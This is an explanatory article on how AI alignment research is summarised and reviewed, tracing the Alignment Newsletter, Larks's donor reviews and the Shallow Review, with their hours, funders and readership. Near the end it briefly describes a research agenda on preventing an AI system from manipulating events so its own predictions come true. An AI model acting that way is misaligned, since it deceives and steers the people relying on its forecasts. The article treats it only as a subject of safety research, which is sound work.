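# Who Maintains the Digests, Reviews and Reading Lists of AI Alignment Research

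## What research synthesis is and why alignment research needs it

Research synthesis selects, summarizes, orders or judges existing research instead of adding new results. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and is part of AI safety, the wider field of work on preventing serious harm from AI. Synthesis in alignment takes the form of newsletters, annual reviews, databases, reading lists, courses and surveys. Alignment researchers publish in conference proceedings, preprints, forum posts and company reports, and newcomers, researchers and funders rely on synthesis to find out what exists. Most of these synthesis projects began with one person or a small team, and some ended when the person who started them moved on to other work.

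### The forms it takes

Social scientists often use the term more narrowly. Cooper and Hedges, in *Research Synthesis as a Scientific Process*, describe synthesis as integrating empirical studies to reach generalizations, and the handbook their chapter opens devotes considerable space to statistical methods for pooling results. Schick-Makaroff, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *What Synthesis Methodology Should I Use?*, treat it as an umbrella term for every approach to combining research findings. This broader definition suits alignment better because much of the alignment literature consists of arguments, research proposals and one-off experiments, which can't be averaged.

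Cooper and Hedges compare a science to a building, and this comparison does carry over to alignment research. Theorists draw the blueprints, researchers supply the bricks, and synthesists lay them. Cooper and Hedges add that anyone who has tried synthesis knows that several blueprints are in circulation at once and that the bricks come in a baffling range of shapes.

Research synthesis in alignment commonly takes six forms. A digest is a regular publication that summarizes new research, such as the Alignment Newsletter, which ran from 2018 to 2022. A literature review describes the state of a body of work at one point in time. One example is the yearly Shallow Review of technical AI safety, whose third edition Stephen McAleese helped to write. A database stores records in fixed fields so that readers can search and sort them, as the MIT AI Risk Repository does with descriptions of risks.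 A reading list puts works in order for newcomers. The researcher Victoria Krakovna posted one on her blog in 2017, and the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists it as further reading on its *AI safety* page. A course adds a timetable and usually a teacher to a reading list, and the training organization BlueDot Impact runs several. A survey is a long academic paper that maps a whole field under its own scheme. *AI Alignment* (2023) organizes the field around four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

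Cooper and Hedges sort reviews by six characteristics: focus, goal, perspective, coverage, organization and audience. Coverage and perspective matter most here. Coverage ranges from trying to include everything, as in a bibliographic database, to choosing a few central works, as in a reading list. It would therefore be a mistake to fault a reading list for its gaps. Perspective ranges from neutral representation to open advocacy, and Cooper and Hedges think reviewers who attempt complete neutrality will probably fail.

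Synthesis nearly always involves curation, choosing which works readers should notice and showing how they relate. In *Creative Destruction*, the sociologists McMahan and McFarland (2021) compare some reviews to a subway map, which leaves out most of the city and exaggerates the landmarks. They also measured how reviews redirect later citations. The need for synthesis is old. They cite the historian Derek Price, who traced the scientific paper to seventeenth-century periodicals meant to digest the books and doings of learned Europe for readers who could not keep up.

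A synthesis goes out of date as its subject changes, so it needs a maintainer, a person who keeps it correct and current after it first appears. A living review is one that its authors update continually or on a fixed schedule. The physics journal *Living Reviews in Relativity* has published such reviews since 1998. Maintainers now also have to check for invented references, which are titles, links or findings that a language model produces and that match no real source.

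### A growing literature in many places

The planners of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting papers in 2026, looked at the existing outlets and found none with a strong claim to be the field's home. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are quicker, but the planners think they reward short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed reviewers. Workshops filter poorly. Preprints, institute reports and forum posts come out almost at once, but only the most popular reliably attract deep expert review. The planners have a motive to emphasize these faults because they are launching a journal of their own. Still, researchers do treat informal posts as part of the literature. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) cites Alignment Forum posts alongside a 1963 paper by the mathematician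 Andrei Kolmogorov and the AlphaFold paper in *Nature*. A newcomer who searches an index of journals and proceedings will miss those posts.

Even the peer-reviewed part of the literature is now too large for one person to read. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Keeping up with them would have meant reading less than one paper a week in 2020 and three and a half a day in 2025. The count excludes forum posts and company reports.

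The size of the field depends heavily on how it is defined. Silva's definition covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and Silva acknowledges that this was a design choice. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition that includes robustness, explainability and bias. In *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO's staff call the field "young, quickly evolving, and poorly defined" and ask readers to treat their numbers as estimates. ETO's *AI safety* data page lists 11,829 articles with a US author for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. Silva found 2,182 safety papers for 2020 to 2025. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, because ETO also searched far more than the ten conferences Silva covered, but the totals differ by a factor of about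 25, so any figure for the size of the field should be quoted with its definition. Both sources show growth. People who maintain digests, reviews and reading lists also have to decide what counts as part of the field, usually with less time to think about it.

The number of people working on AI safety has also grown. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022, with slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and fast growth after that. McAleese built the estimate from a list of organizations and their websites. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that this measures staff at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and probably misses many academics. The list counted 10 technical staff in the commenter's own group, where the commenter would have said 18.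 The objection looks right, because papers multiplied far faster in Silva's figures than staff did in McAleese's, which suggests that many authors work elsewhere. The commenter also noticed that Chinese groups were missing. In ETO's data, articles with a Chinese author more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. Someone who compiles a review from the organizations they already know could overlook much of this work.

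The volume of research would be less of a problem if everyone worked in the same way. But alignment seems to have little field coherence, meaning that its researchers share few problems, terms and central works. *AI Alignment* describes the field as held together "by a shared goal, as opposed to a shared methodology". The split between alignment and AI ethics is wider still. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed a network of 6,442 conference papers and found a homophily of 83.1%, a measure of how far links stay inside one camp. Removing even a small number of bridging authors or papers sharply increased the separation. A synthesist therefore has to translate between groups as well as keep up with their work.

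### How established sciences get their reviews

Older sciences also struggle with the amount of research published, and they have built institutions to deal with it. The publisher Annual Reviews published its first volume, on biochemistry, in 1932. Its *Impact Report* (2023) lists 51 journals and 1,129 review articles by 3,448 authors from 67 countries. Authors do not have to volunteer, because an editorial board decides which topics need a review and invites experts to write them. Hundreds of researchers sit on the editorial committees, a permanent staff produces the volumes, and libraries pay through subscriptions. When Annual Reviews moved to open access, it kept the library funding, reasoning that it should not invite people to write reviews and then charge them.

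Handbooks and professional organizations also support research synthesis. The handbook that Cooper and Hedges introduce covers the review process from framing the question to presenting the results. The American Psychological Association provides psychologists with PsycINFO, a reference database. In health research, according to *Scoping review of evidence synthesis*, bodies such as the Cochrane Collaboration and the Joanna Briggs Institute publish methodological guidelines for reviews, so readers can check a new review against a known standard.

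Alignment had almost none of this in the 2010s. It had no journal of its own, let alone one that commissioned reviews. The closest thing to a professional society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, dates from 2024, according to McAleese's list. *AI Alignment*, which partly serves as a handbook, came out in 2023. ETO's staff also point out that the main research repositories have no single AI safety category for readers to subscribe to.

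The explanation is partly that the community grew up mainly outside universities, as Silva notes, and partly that the founders of the Alignment Forum chose a different format. In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum wiki, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum, with faster and more comprehensive peer review, now looked more promising. The choice was reasonable for speed. But an editorial board can notice that a review is missing and ask someone to write it. Unless someone takes on that role on a forum, a review appears only if a member happens to want to write one.

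### The websites and the funders

The Alignment Forum opened officially on 29 October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. The launch announcement on the Forum described a single online hub for alignment researchers, with an easier way in for newcomers. The team behind LessWrong, an older site for essays on reasoning and AI, built it. Every Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, and Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Forum, according to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization. Each site keeps its own reputation scores. Shortly before the Forum's third anniversary, its *Welcome & FAQ!* reported about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers.

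These sites host much of the research and most of the informal reviews of it, so the reviews depend on the sites' funding. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both sites. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records grants of $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million went to LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the rest was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other activities. In December 2025, Lightcone asked the public for about $2 million to get through the next year. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* has shown $1,457,155 toward that goal, though donors could also give directly. The money also pays for work beyond the two websites, including an events campus.

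Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a large funder of AI safety work. Smaller grants to individuals often come from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which part-time grantmakers run in rotation. Its managers describe it as one of the biggest funders of technical safety research, especially by people at an early stage and outside universities. Two other recurring funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, both support the Alignment Journal. A maintainer who needs a salary has fairly few funders to ask, and most of them make grants for a year or two at a time.

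### Key-person dependence and four questions

Key-person dependence is the degree to which a project would stop if one or two particular people left. Annual Reviews has very little of it, because its articles average about three authors and an editorial board can invite someone else if an author declines. By late 2023, the biochemistry journal was preparing its 93rd volume, long after the people who started it had gone.

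Four questions make it possible to compare alignment projects with that standard and with one another:

1. Who does the work?
2. How many hours does it take?
3. Who pays?
4. What happens when the maker stops?

The hours a maintainer works determine how much it would cost to replace them. A volunteer can take over a task that needs two hours a week, but one that needs twenty is a job that someone has to fund. Unpaid work is harder to hand over than it looks because it leaves no budget for the next person, and a funder who has never paid for it may not know what it costs.

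Only the last question gives direct evidence of dependence, and only after somebody has left. Until then, the other answers only allow a guess. The damage also depends on the form of the synthesis. When a digest stops, readers notice the missing issue, and the back issues remain a fair record of their period. But a database can stay online for years after its last update and still look complete, so a newcomer who searches it can't easily tell which papers are missing.

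## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Rohin Shah sent out the first Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient. He was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and he later moved to the AI company DeepMind. By July 2022 he and a changing group of helpers had put out 173 issues of summaries and opinions on new alignment research, and none has appeared since. While the newsletter was running, Shah published figures on its readers and the hours it took, which show fairly precisely why it depended on him.

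The newsletter began at a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members save time by taking turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already had a system for finding papers and took notes on what he read, so he offered to do the whole job himself. He ran the newsletter inside CHAI for a little under two months before making it public, and by the fourth internal issue he had found that he couldn't summarize everything. Shah explained in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that he practised in private because people have limited willingness to try new things. If several alignment newsletters had already failed, he thought, readers would have expected his to fail too and wouldn't have subscribed.

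### How Shah made an issue

Shah looked for new work in other newsletters, on blogs and Twitter, and on a site that filtered new preprints. He could usually decide in about five minutes whether to include something, but reading it and writing it up took far longer.

A full entry had a summary and a separate opinion. In the summary, Shah included only statements that the original authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if they were central to the article, he reported them and typically disagreed in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both the summary and the opinion. He thought readers needed to hear from someone who had no part in the work, because researchers write up work they believe is important. However, he avoided harsh criticism in public. When a paper left him with a bad impression, he estimated about a 90% chance that he would think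 better of it after talking to the authors. He put strong critiques in a private edition for CHAI.

Every entry also went into a spreadsheet, and a script turned the new rows into an email and caught some mistakes, such as an opinion without a summary. Shah regarded the spreadsheet as the main product and the weekly email as a log of changes to it. He searched it a couple of times a week and advised busy readers to ignore the emails and look up papers there when they needed them. Its coverage depended on what he knew. In 2019 it had no newsletter content from before 2018, and he often skipped good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, because he found it hard to understand.

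Issue 173 is a good example of the finished product. Its highlights were two papers from DeepMind, where Shah worked by then. One was about how large a language model to train, and on how much data, for a fixed amount of computation. Shah began with the main result, which was that a model called Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model and four times the data, did better for the same training computation. He then told readers they could skip to his opinion, but for those who read on he explained how the researchers fitted their curves and what followed from them. With ten times the computation, one should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data, whereas earlier work had implied 5.5 times the size and 1.8 times the data. In his opinion, he wrote that simple extrapolation pointed to earlier dates for the arrival of advanced AI, but that one well-known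 forecasting model might point to later ones.

This is more than most abstracts offer. But the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's text also contains a slip. Shah wrote that existing models were "significantly overtrained", but the result he then described was that they had been trained on too little data for their size. Readers who never opened the original paper could easily have missed the slip.

### The cost in hours

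In the first year each issue took about 15 hours of Shah's time, or 15 to 20 hours including the work of two other writers. Over the year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter. He estimated that it added only 300 to 400 hours to his work, because he would have read and summarized many of the papers for his own benefit anyway. Even those added hours were comparable to the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including the papers and talks.

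At first the newsletter added four or five hours a week to the reading Shah would have done anyway, since he was new to the field and wanted to read widely. A year later he had less to learn and was less inclined to read so many papers, so the newsletter added eight to ten hours, although the total time it took had barely changed.

It also means that the newsletter would have been harder to replace than it was for Shah to write. A funder would have had to pay a new editor for all 15 to 20 hours, close to half a working week, unless that editor was also a junior researcher who wanted to read everything.

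Shah thought the newsletter was worth the time, but without much confidence. The benefit to his own reputation and CHAI's would not have justified the hours by itself. Researchers thanked him often enough to convince him that they were getting something from it, though he admitted that he did not have a clear idea what.

### Who read it

The newsletter had 889 subscribers after one year and 2,443 after three. By May 2022 it had over 2,600, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah did almost nothing to publicize it after the launch. In one week, however, 112 people subscribed, most of them because of a tweet by the policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favorite newsletters.

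| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Other people who could write for it | 2 | 9, over half of them inactive |

The number of people opening a typical issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, but the number who clicked through to an original hardly changed. Based on the rates in the table, it was between 90 and 130 in 2019 and about 100 in 2021. Shah offered several explanations, including that he now covered fewer items and explained each one more fully, so readers needed the source less. If that is right, then by 2021 most readers knew the papers mainly through his account of them.

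Most subscribers can't have been alignment researchers. In 2019 Shah estimated that even if nearly everyone working on technical safety, strategy and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found that he had met eight of them. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in catastrophic risks, and he couldn't easily find another five. For nearly everyone he didn't already know, he couldn't work out why they had subscribed.

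Feedback was scarce too. Shah got a comment on the content about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague. When he asked directly in 2019, one reader replied that without the newsletter they didn't know how they would find all the relevant new papers and posts. A survey in 2021 drew 66 responses, disproportionately from people in the field. They rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 overall, and the most common comment was that it helped them keep up, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum. The respondents were under 3% of subscribers and probably liked the newsletter more than most. Still, their comments fit Shah's original purpose, which was to tell researchers about work outside their own specialty.

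### Sharing the work

By the summer of 2019 Shah was managing only one issue every two weeks and had a backlog of over 100 articles. Two researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, had been writing summaries since the previous autumn, but they did only two to five hours of the work on each issue. One reader suggested setting up a small publishing organization and thought editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah didn't see the point of an organization, which would be costly to create. He said that if he edited full time, the newsletter would double in length and people wouldn't read most of it. He also thought a full-time researcher did more good by doing research than by summarizing other people's.

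In August, Shah (2019) advertised for writers and a publisher in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*. The writers would choose their own articles and might be paid, while the publisher would handle proofreading, formatting and sending. Writers had to submit a sample summary and opinion. Because Shah would have to train them, most also had to be likely to contribute at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month. He wanted more writers partly to bring in more opinions. He had developed idiosyncratic beliefs, he wrote, and had become worse at reading other people's posts from the author's point of view.

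By late September the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Everyone who helped could choose to be paid. CHAI did not say what the rates were or where the money came from.

For a while this worked much as Shah had hoped. Weekly issues resumed, he spent less time on them, and the new writers were easier to train than he had expected. Most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries. But by April 2021, over half of the nine people besides Shah who could in theory contribute had stopped, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah was again writing most of the content, while Arndt and Sawyer Bernath, of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, handled publication.

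Shah didn't count this as a failure. He said that keeping the team going would have meant recruiting new people periodically, and he had decided not to because he now wanted to write a different sort of newsletter. His explanation seems fair, but it also shows that the team had done little to reduce the newsletter's dependence on him. Publishing, the job he handed over most completely, had taken him about half an hour an issue. Others could share the summarizing, but only as long as Shah kept finding and training them. He was also the only person responsible for deciding what the newsletter was for.

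Volunteers also helped the newsletter reach more people. Xiaohu Zhu offered to translate issues into Mandarin, and Robert Miles recorded them as a podcast.

### From overview to selection

In 2019 Shah worried that there would soon be too much research to summarize. Two years later there was more research, but he was summarizing fewer articles per issue, at greater length, because his idea of what to include had changed.

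Early on, Shah mostly wrote what he called advertisements, which state a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. Over time he moved toward explanations, which also give the key insight, define the jargon and include examples, so that readers can skip the paper. Some topics got a whole issue. Explanations take longer to write, so he had to choose which articles to cover, and he increasingly relied on his own understanding of alignment to do so. His views had settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. Before that, he recalled, everything felt confusing and his opinions changed wildly every couple of months.

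He warned readers that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set of articles, and that the newsletter was no longer as good a source for an overview of the field. He also told them not to treat inclusion as a judgment of anyone's work. He highlighted an article if most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading it, regardless of how much good the research might do. For example, a paper full of practical tips for training models on human feedback could be very valuable but of no use to the many researchers who don't train models that way. In issue 149, which set out this policy, he said that he still tried to cover almost every new high-quality paper or post directly about alignment. He mainly cut work that was relevant to alignment but not directly about it.

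An expert's selection is arguably more useful to a busy researcher than a longer list. But the change conflicted with one aim of the 2019 recruitment, which was to dilute Shah's opinions with other people's. It also made the newsletter much harder to pass on, because a new editor can learn to summarize the week's papers but can't easily take over a newsletter about what Shah thinks is important.

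### The worry about information cascades

In 2019, Shah himself raised the possibility that the newsletter could cause an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all come to believe something merely because it had appeared there, and then become too confident when they saw that everyone else believed it too.

He thought the risk was small, for three reasons. The newsletter contained so much material that no single idea was likely to stick with all its readers, so only big ideas he repeated often could spread this way. His best example of such an idea was his general opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on superintelligent AI, but that picture was still prevalent among researchers after a year of the newsletter. Finally, he would have been surprised if researchers accepted a big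 idea solely because their colleagues did, although he conceded that they might give their colleagues' opinions too much weight.

A reader agreed with him, arguing that the newsletter clearly separated Shah's opinion from the authors' claims and that people in this community were unusually alert to cascades. Shah was less sure about the separation. He pointed out that newspaper readers also know a journalist is separate from the people in the story, and they often believe the journalist anyway. He worried mainly about researchers reading outside their own area, where they were in a poor position to object. The reader also suggested printing two people's opinions on the same paper, which would probably have been the best safeguard but would have required the larger team to last.

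Shah's first reason looks weaker for 2021 than for 2019. By then he was covering fewer articles, choosing them partly for how well they fitted his views, and explaining them so fully that few readers clicked through. His example about Bostrom and Yudkowsky supports his reason, but most researchers had already made up their minds on that question, so it is weak evidence about narrower technical claims, where a reader might have had no opinion before reading Shah's. Readers also had no chance to disagree with what the newsletter left out. Nobody seems to have measured whether beliefs spread through the newsletter, so one can say only that the conditions for it became more favorable while Shah's influence on the big disputes stayed modest.

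### The last issue

Shah believed that a project shouldn't stop and start with its maker's mood, and he began the newsletter in 2018 with a private commitment to at least six months. In 2019 he replaced this with a rolling three-month commitment, which held as long as most other people thought the newsletter was valuable. If he decided to stop, he would keep publishing for three months while he figured out what should happen next.

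The newsletter ended without an announcement. On 5 July 2022, after a gap of some months, Shah apologized to readers in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022). He said he had been very busy and "realistically, I was also a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but wouldn't promise a weekly schedule. The issue had none of the usual research summaries. It listed job openings, prizes and other notices whose deadlines hadn't passed, including a survey about which alignment resources people found useful.

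Issue 173, which included the Chinchilla summary, followed on 21 July and was the last. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the running list of issues on LessWrong, still ended with it in November 2025, as did a podcast directory's list of the newsletter's episodes in April 2026. Both lists still described the newsletter as weekly. Shah gave no hint in issue 173 that he was stopping, and he doesn't seem to have published a closing notice.

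The three-month commitment didn't help, if Shah still considered himself bound by it. It applied to a decision to stop, which he may never have made. An editor who gets busy and misses a week, then a month, has no obvious point to start the three months or look for a successor.

In a later discussion about whether alignment researchers should publicly review one another's posts, Shah described a similar problem with his time. He already gave authors private feedback, and he said that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He was talking about reviews, but he faced the same two demands when writing the newsletter.

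### Could a part-time editor have replaced him?

In October 2022, three months after the last issue, a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum introduced another newsletter for alignment research, the ML Safety Updates, and linked to Shah's first retrospective. In a 2023 online discussion about founding an alignment journal, one participant complained that alignment newsletters didn't survive and noted that Shah's attempt to revive his own had been brief. The participant proposed that LessWrong hire part-time staff to gather alignment work from around the web and produce a newsletter for the Alignment Forum, and thought this didn't require someone of Shah's competence. Another participant replied that doing it well took very rare skills, because summarizing papers is hard and having relevant, interesting opinions about them is harder.

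The newsletter's history gives some support to each of them. Shah found his recruits easier to train than he had expected, and most wrote good summaries, so the ability to summarize can't have been very rare among people who already knew the field. He had also asked them to choose articles and give opinions on them. But by 2021 over half had stopped and he was again writing most of the newsletter, so none had shown that they could do the whole job every week.

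In the 2021 survey, respondents rated the newsletter's regular summaries 4.27 out of 5 and its opinions 3.95, although in 2019 Shah had called the opinions probably its key feature. The long single-topic issues, which relied most on Shah's own understanding, were rated lowest at 3.88. These differences are small, the 66 respondents were self-selected, and their high rating for the newsletter as a whole may have depended on trusting the person who chose the papers. Still, the ratings suggest that a competent part-time editor who only summarized new work could have kept much of what readers valued. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours, which was about right for a part-time job.

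## Annual reviews of the field: Larks, then the Shallow Review

Donors deciding in December where to give want to know which organizations did good work that year and which of those are short of funds. From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous author, Larks, tried to answer both questions in a long annual review, written unpaid and alongside a job. Larks ended the series on 30 August 2022, less than six weeks after Shah sent out the last issue of the Alignment Newsletter. In November 2023, Gavin Leech and colleagues started the Shallow Review, a yearly index of technical research. It helps people find research but offers little guidance on which charities to choose.

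### How Larks compared charities

Larks borrowed the approach from GiveWell, which assesses global health charities for donors, and from stock analysts. Larks judged each organization's research for the year and compared it with the budget to estimate roughly how much the organization achieved for its money. Larks also compared each organization's reserves with its budget to see how soon it would need more money. The 2021 edition covered work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Larks hoped that a donor who had not followed the field all year could read the review and choose about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers.

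Comparing an organization's work with its budget shows the average value of its spending, but donors care about what the next dollar would add. An organization can do excellent work on last year's budget and have no good use for a larger one. The figures for reserves help only partly, because they show when the money will run out but not what more money would achieve.

The entry on GovAI, a policy research group in Oxford, is a good example. Larks began by explaining that GovAI had left the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University, in 2021, partly so that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at DeepMind. Larks thought GovAI's earlier work was quite good and expected that to continue, though the group might miss the university's prestige.

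The entry was mostly short assessments of papers. One paper studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. Larks called it very detailed but wasn't sure how much anyone could learn from it, since perhaps neither side had been negotiating in earnest. Larks also doubted that a paper on electricity and military power had much bearing on very advanced AI. Larks gave only the title and a link for a paper on where AI researchers want to emigrate.

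The entry ended with GovAI's finances. It had about $3.5 million in cash and expected that to last two to three years, or less if it grew faster. This implies a budget of roughly $1.2 million to $1.75 million a year. GovAI wasn't actively asking for donations. A donor could conclude from the entry that GovAI did decent work and didn't urgently need money.

Other organizations were harder to assess. FHI couldn't share its accounts because Oxford University had banned it from fundraising, for reasons Larks didn't know. CHAI, the Berkeley center where Shah started his newsletter, published far more than one person could cover. Larks would have reviewed all the work of a small organization with a single report, but reviewed only the CHAI pieces that looked most relevant and warned readers that this understated the center's output.

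Larks also challenged the research. In a paper listed under CHAI, Andrew Critch had described how competition between AI companies might end in human extinction even if each company's AI did what it was supposed to. Larks replied that competition that fierce is normally great for consumers, and that companies with no profit to spare could hardly afford to fortify themselves against humanity, which would also be their richest customer. Even if Larks was wrong, donors learned why someone might not be persuaded by the paper.

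Since 2018 the reviews had also treated being in the San Francisco Bay Area as mild evidence against a group. After the 2021 edition, a reader suggested checking this by comparing similar groups inside and outside the area. Larks doubted there were enough groups for a proper test. Larks added that location hardly mattered for an organization whose research one could read, and that Larks had probably supported Bay Area groups more often than others anyway.

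Readers noticed that Larks had put the AI company Anthropic in the wrong city and shortened Lightcone Infrastructure's name. A more serious mistake was leaving infra-Bayesianism out of both the 2020 and 2021 reviews. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn when none of its models of the world is quite right, and MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. When a reader asked about the omission, Larks agreed that the work seemed to be affiliated with MIRI and perhaps should have been included. Larks sorted research by organization, so work with a loose affiliation was easy to miss.

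### Could anyone judge the research?

Larks didn't want donors simply to copy the recommendations, so in the 2020 edition Larks encoded them with a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Readers could decode them in seconds but wouldn't read them by accident. Alex Flint admired this in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*. Flint also thought that summarizing a year's papers was heroic, and that drawing conclusions about where the field was going was much harder.

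But Flint doubted that anyone could quickly recognize which research had really improved people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI, as Larks had to do to compare charities. Even years later, Flint found it very hard to say which results from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field. He approved of Larks not relying on paper counts, but the alternative was one reader's informed impression, which other people couldn't easily check.

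Flint also objected to Larks's theory of how the field would succeed. Larks thought that researchers draw new people in by finding interesting problems, draw in more by solving them, and then repeat the process. Flint called this "completely wrong". He argued that a growing field produces more noise, and that most people find it hard to do deep work amid noise. Linda Linsefors, who co-founded AI Safety Camp, a training program for new researchers, replied that the noise was less intrusive than Flint supposed. Someone at MIRI had told her that, to a first approximation, he didn't read other people's work.

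A donor who agreed with Flint would give less to organizations whose main achievement was attracting new researchers. Nobody settled the disagreement, but Larks had stated the assumption clearly enough for readers to challenge it, which most grantmakers don't do in public.

Flint also passed on a point from the encoded text, that much of the best research was happening inside large, well-funded organizations, some of which didn't accept donations. Small donors were already running out of useful ways to give almost two years before Larks stopped.

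### Why Larks stopped

In a short note in *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks (2022) announced the decision to stop writing the review, and said the announcement was public in case someone else wanted to take over. The review took a lot of time, and Larks was busy. Larks had also started it partly as a way to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed it for that.

By the 2021 edition, Larks also had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that Larks told readers to assume one with every organization in the review. In earlier years Larks had been strict about such conflicts and had criticized other people for being lax. Anyone would find them hard to avoid entirely, because the people who know a small field well enough to judge it tend to get jobs, grants and friends in it.

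The remaining reason was that large donors had taken over. The two that Larks named were Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were giving heavily to AI safety. Larks thought a small donor now had three options:

- They could give to a large organization that the big funders supported. The big funders would then probably give that much less, so the donation would change almost nothing.
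- They could give to a large organization that the big funders had rejected, in which case the small donor was probably the one making the mistake.
- They could give to a small organization that the big funders hadn't heard of, but Larks probably hadn't heard of it either.

This is a strong argument against writing for small donors, but it depends on the big funders having enough money and good judgment. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its grants ended. Small donors presumably mattered more again after that, at least for a while, but by then the review had ended.

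Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, replied that the review could now be valuable in a different way if Open Philanthropy and FTX read it and changed their minds. He suggested that Larks hire a research assistant, and a reader of the 2021 edition had also thought the work would suit one. Ozzie Gooen, who runs a nonprofit that builds forecasting and evaluation tools, agreed that the review might be worth more than ever, since people were making more decisions about AI safety. He added that Larks probably gave up more to write it, too, because Larks's time had become more valuable. None of the three offered in those replies to pay for an assistant, and Larks doesn't seem to have hired one.

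Larks explained more fully in a later online discussion that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. They got a lot of upvotes, but so did posts that had taken much less effort. When asked whether any donors had benefited, Larks said that some had reported benefiting, occasionally years afterward, but hardly ever gave figures. Larks considered the best response to be from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had mentioned the review somewhere. Larks heard about it only long afterward and didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

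Shah had similar trouble finding out who read his newsletter and why. This probably mattered more for Larks, because the review was meant to influence decisions and Larks could rarely see them. In the same discussion, Austin Chen of Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, offered to consider a retroactive payment and to commission reports for 2022 and 2023. No such reports seem to have appeared. If Chen or someone else had made that offer in 2021, Larks would have known that at least one funder thought the work was worth paying for.

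### The gap before November 2023

Nobody took over the series. One reader asked whether Larks would update it for 2022 and mentioned a recent post that described what each technical group was doing and why. The reader thought the post was a great overview but less useful for deciding where to donate. The ML Safety Updates newsletter reported new research from October 2022, but it didn't assess organizations either.

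In the first Shallow Review, Gavin Leech (2023) wrote that existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old to guide anyone. Researchers had no shared record of which projects others had abandoned or renamed, or why, so lessons from that work could easily be lost. Leech was introducing his own map, which gave him some reason to criticize the others. But he also reported that the active lines of research had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, so even a good map from 2021 would have gone out of date quickly.

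Neither series published an annual review of research from 2022. Larks's last review covered research up to the end of November 2021, and Leech listed mainly results from 2023.

### The first Shallow Review

Leech included research in the index if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He sorted the research by agenda, a line of research that may involve several organizations or only one person. He said that, unlike Larks, he wasn't mainly trying to direct donations, and he suggested that readers give to funds whose staff specialize in choosing what to fund.

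Each entry had the same fields: a one-sentence summary, a theory of how the work could make AI safer, some of the people involved, the number of full-time staff, recent results, published criticism, funders and the amount of funding. The entry on performative prediction, for example, covered research on how to stop an AI system from manipulating events to make its own predictions come true. Rubi Hudson was the only person working on it, with $33,200 from Manifund. Leech listed one result and knew of no published criticism.

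Another field was for Eliezer Yudkowsky's five tests of an organization's trustworthiness, such as whether it could keep secrets. Leech didn't score anyone on them and put a question mark wherever the field appeared. He wanted to remind readers how little people in AI alignment knew about one another, and said he didn't mean it as an insult.

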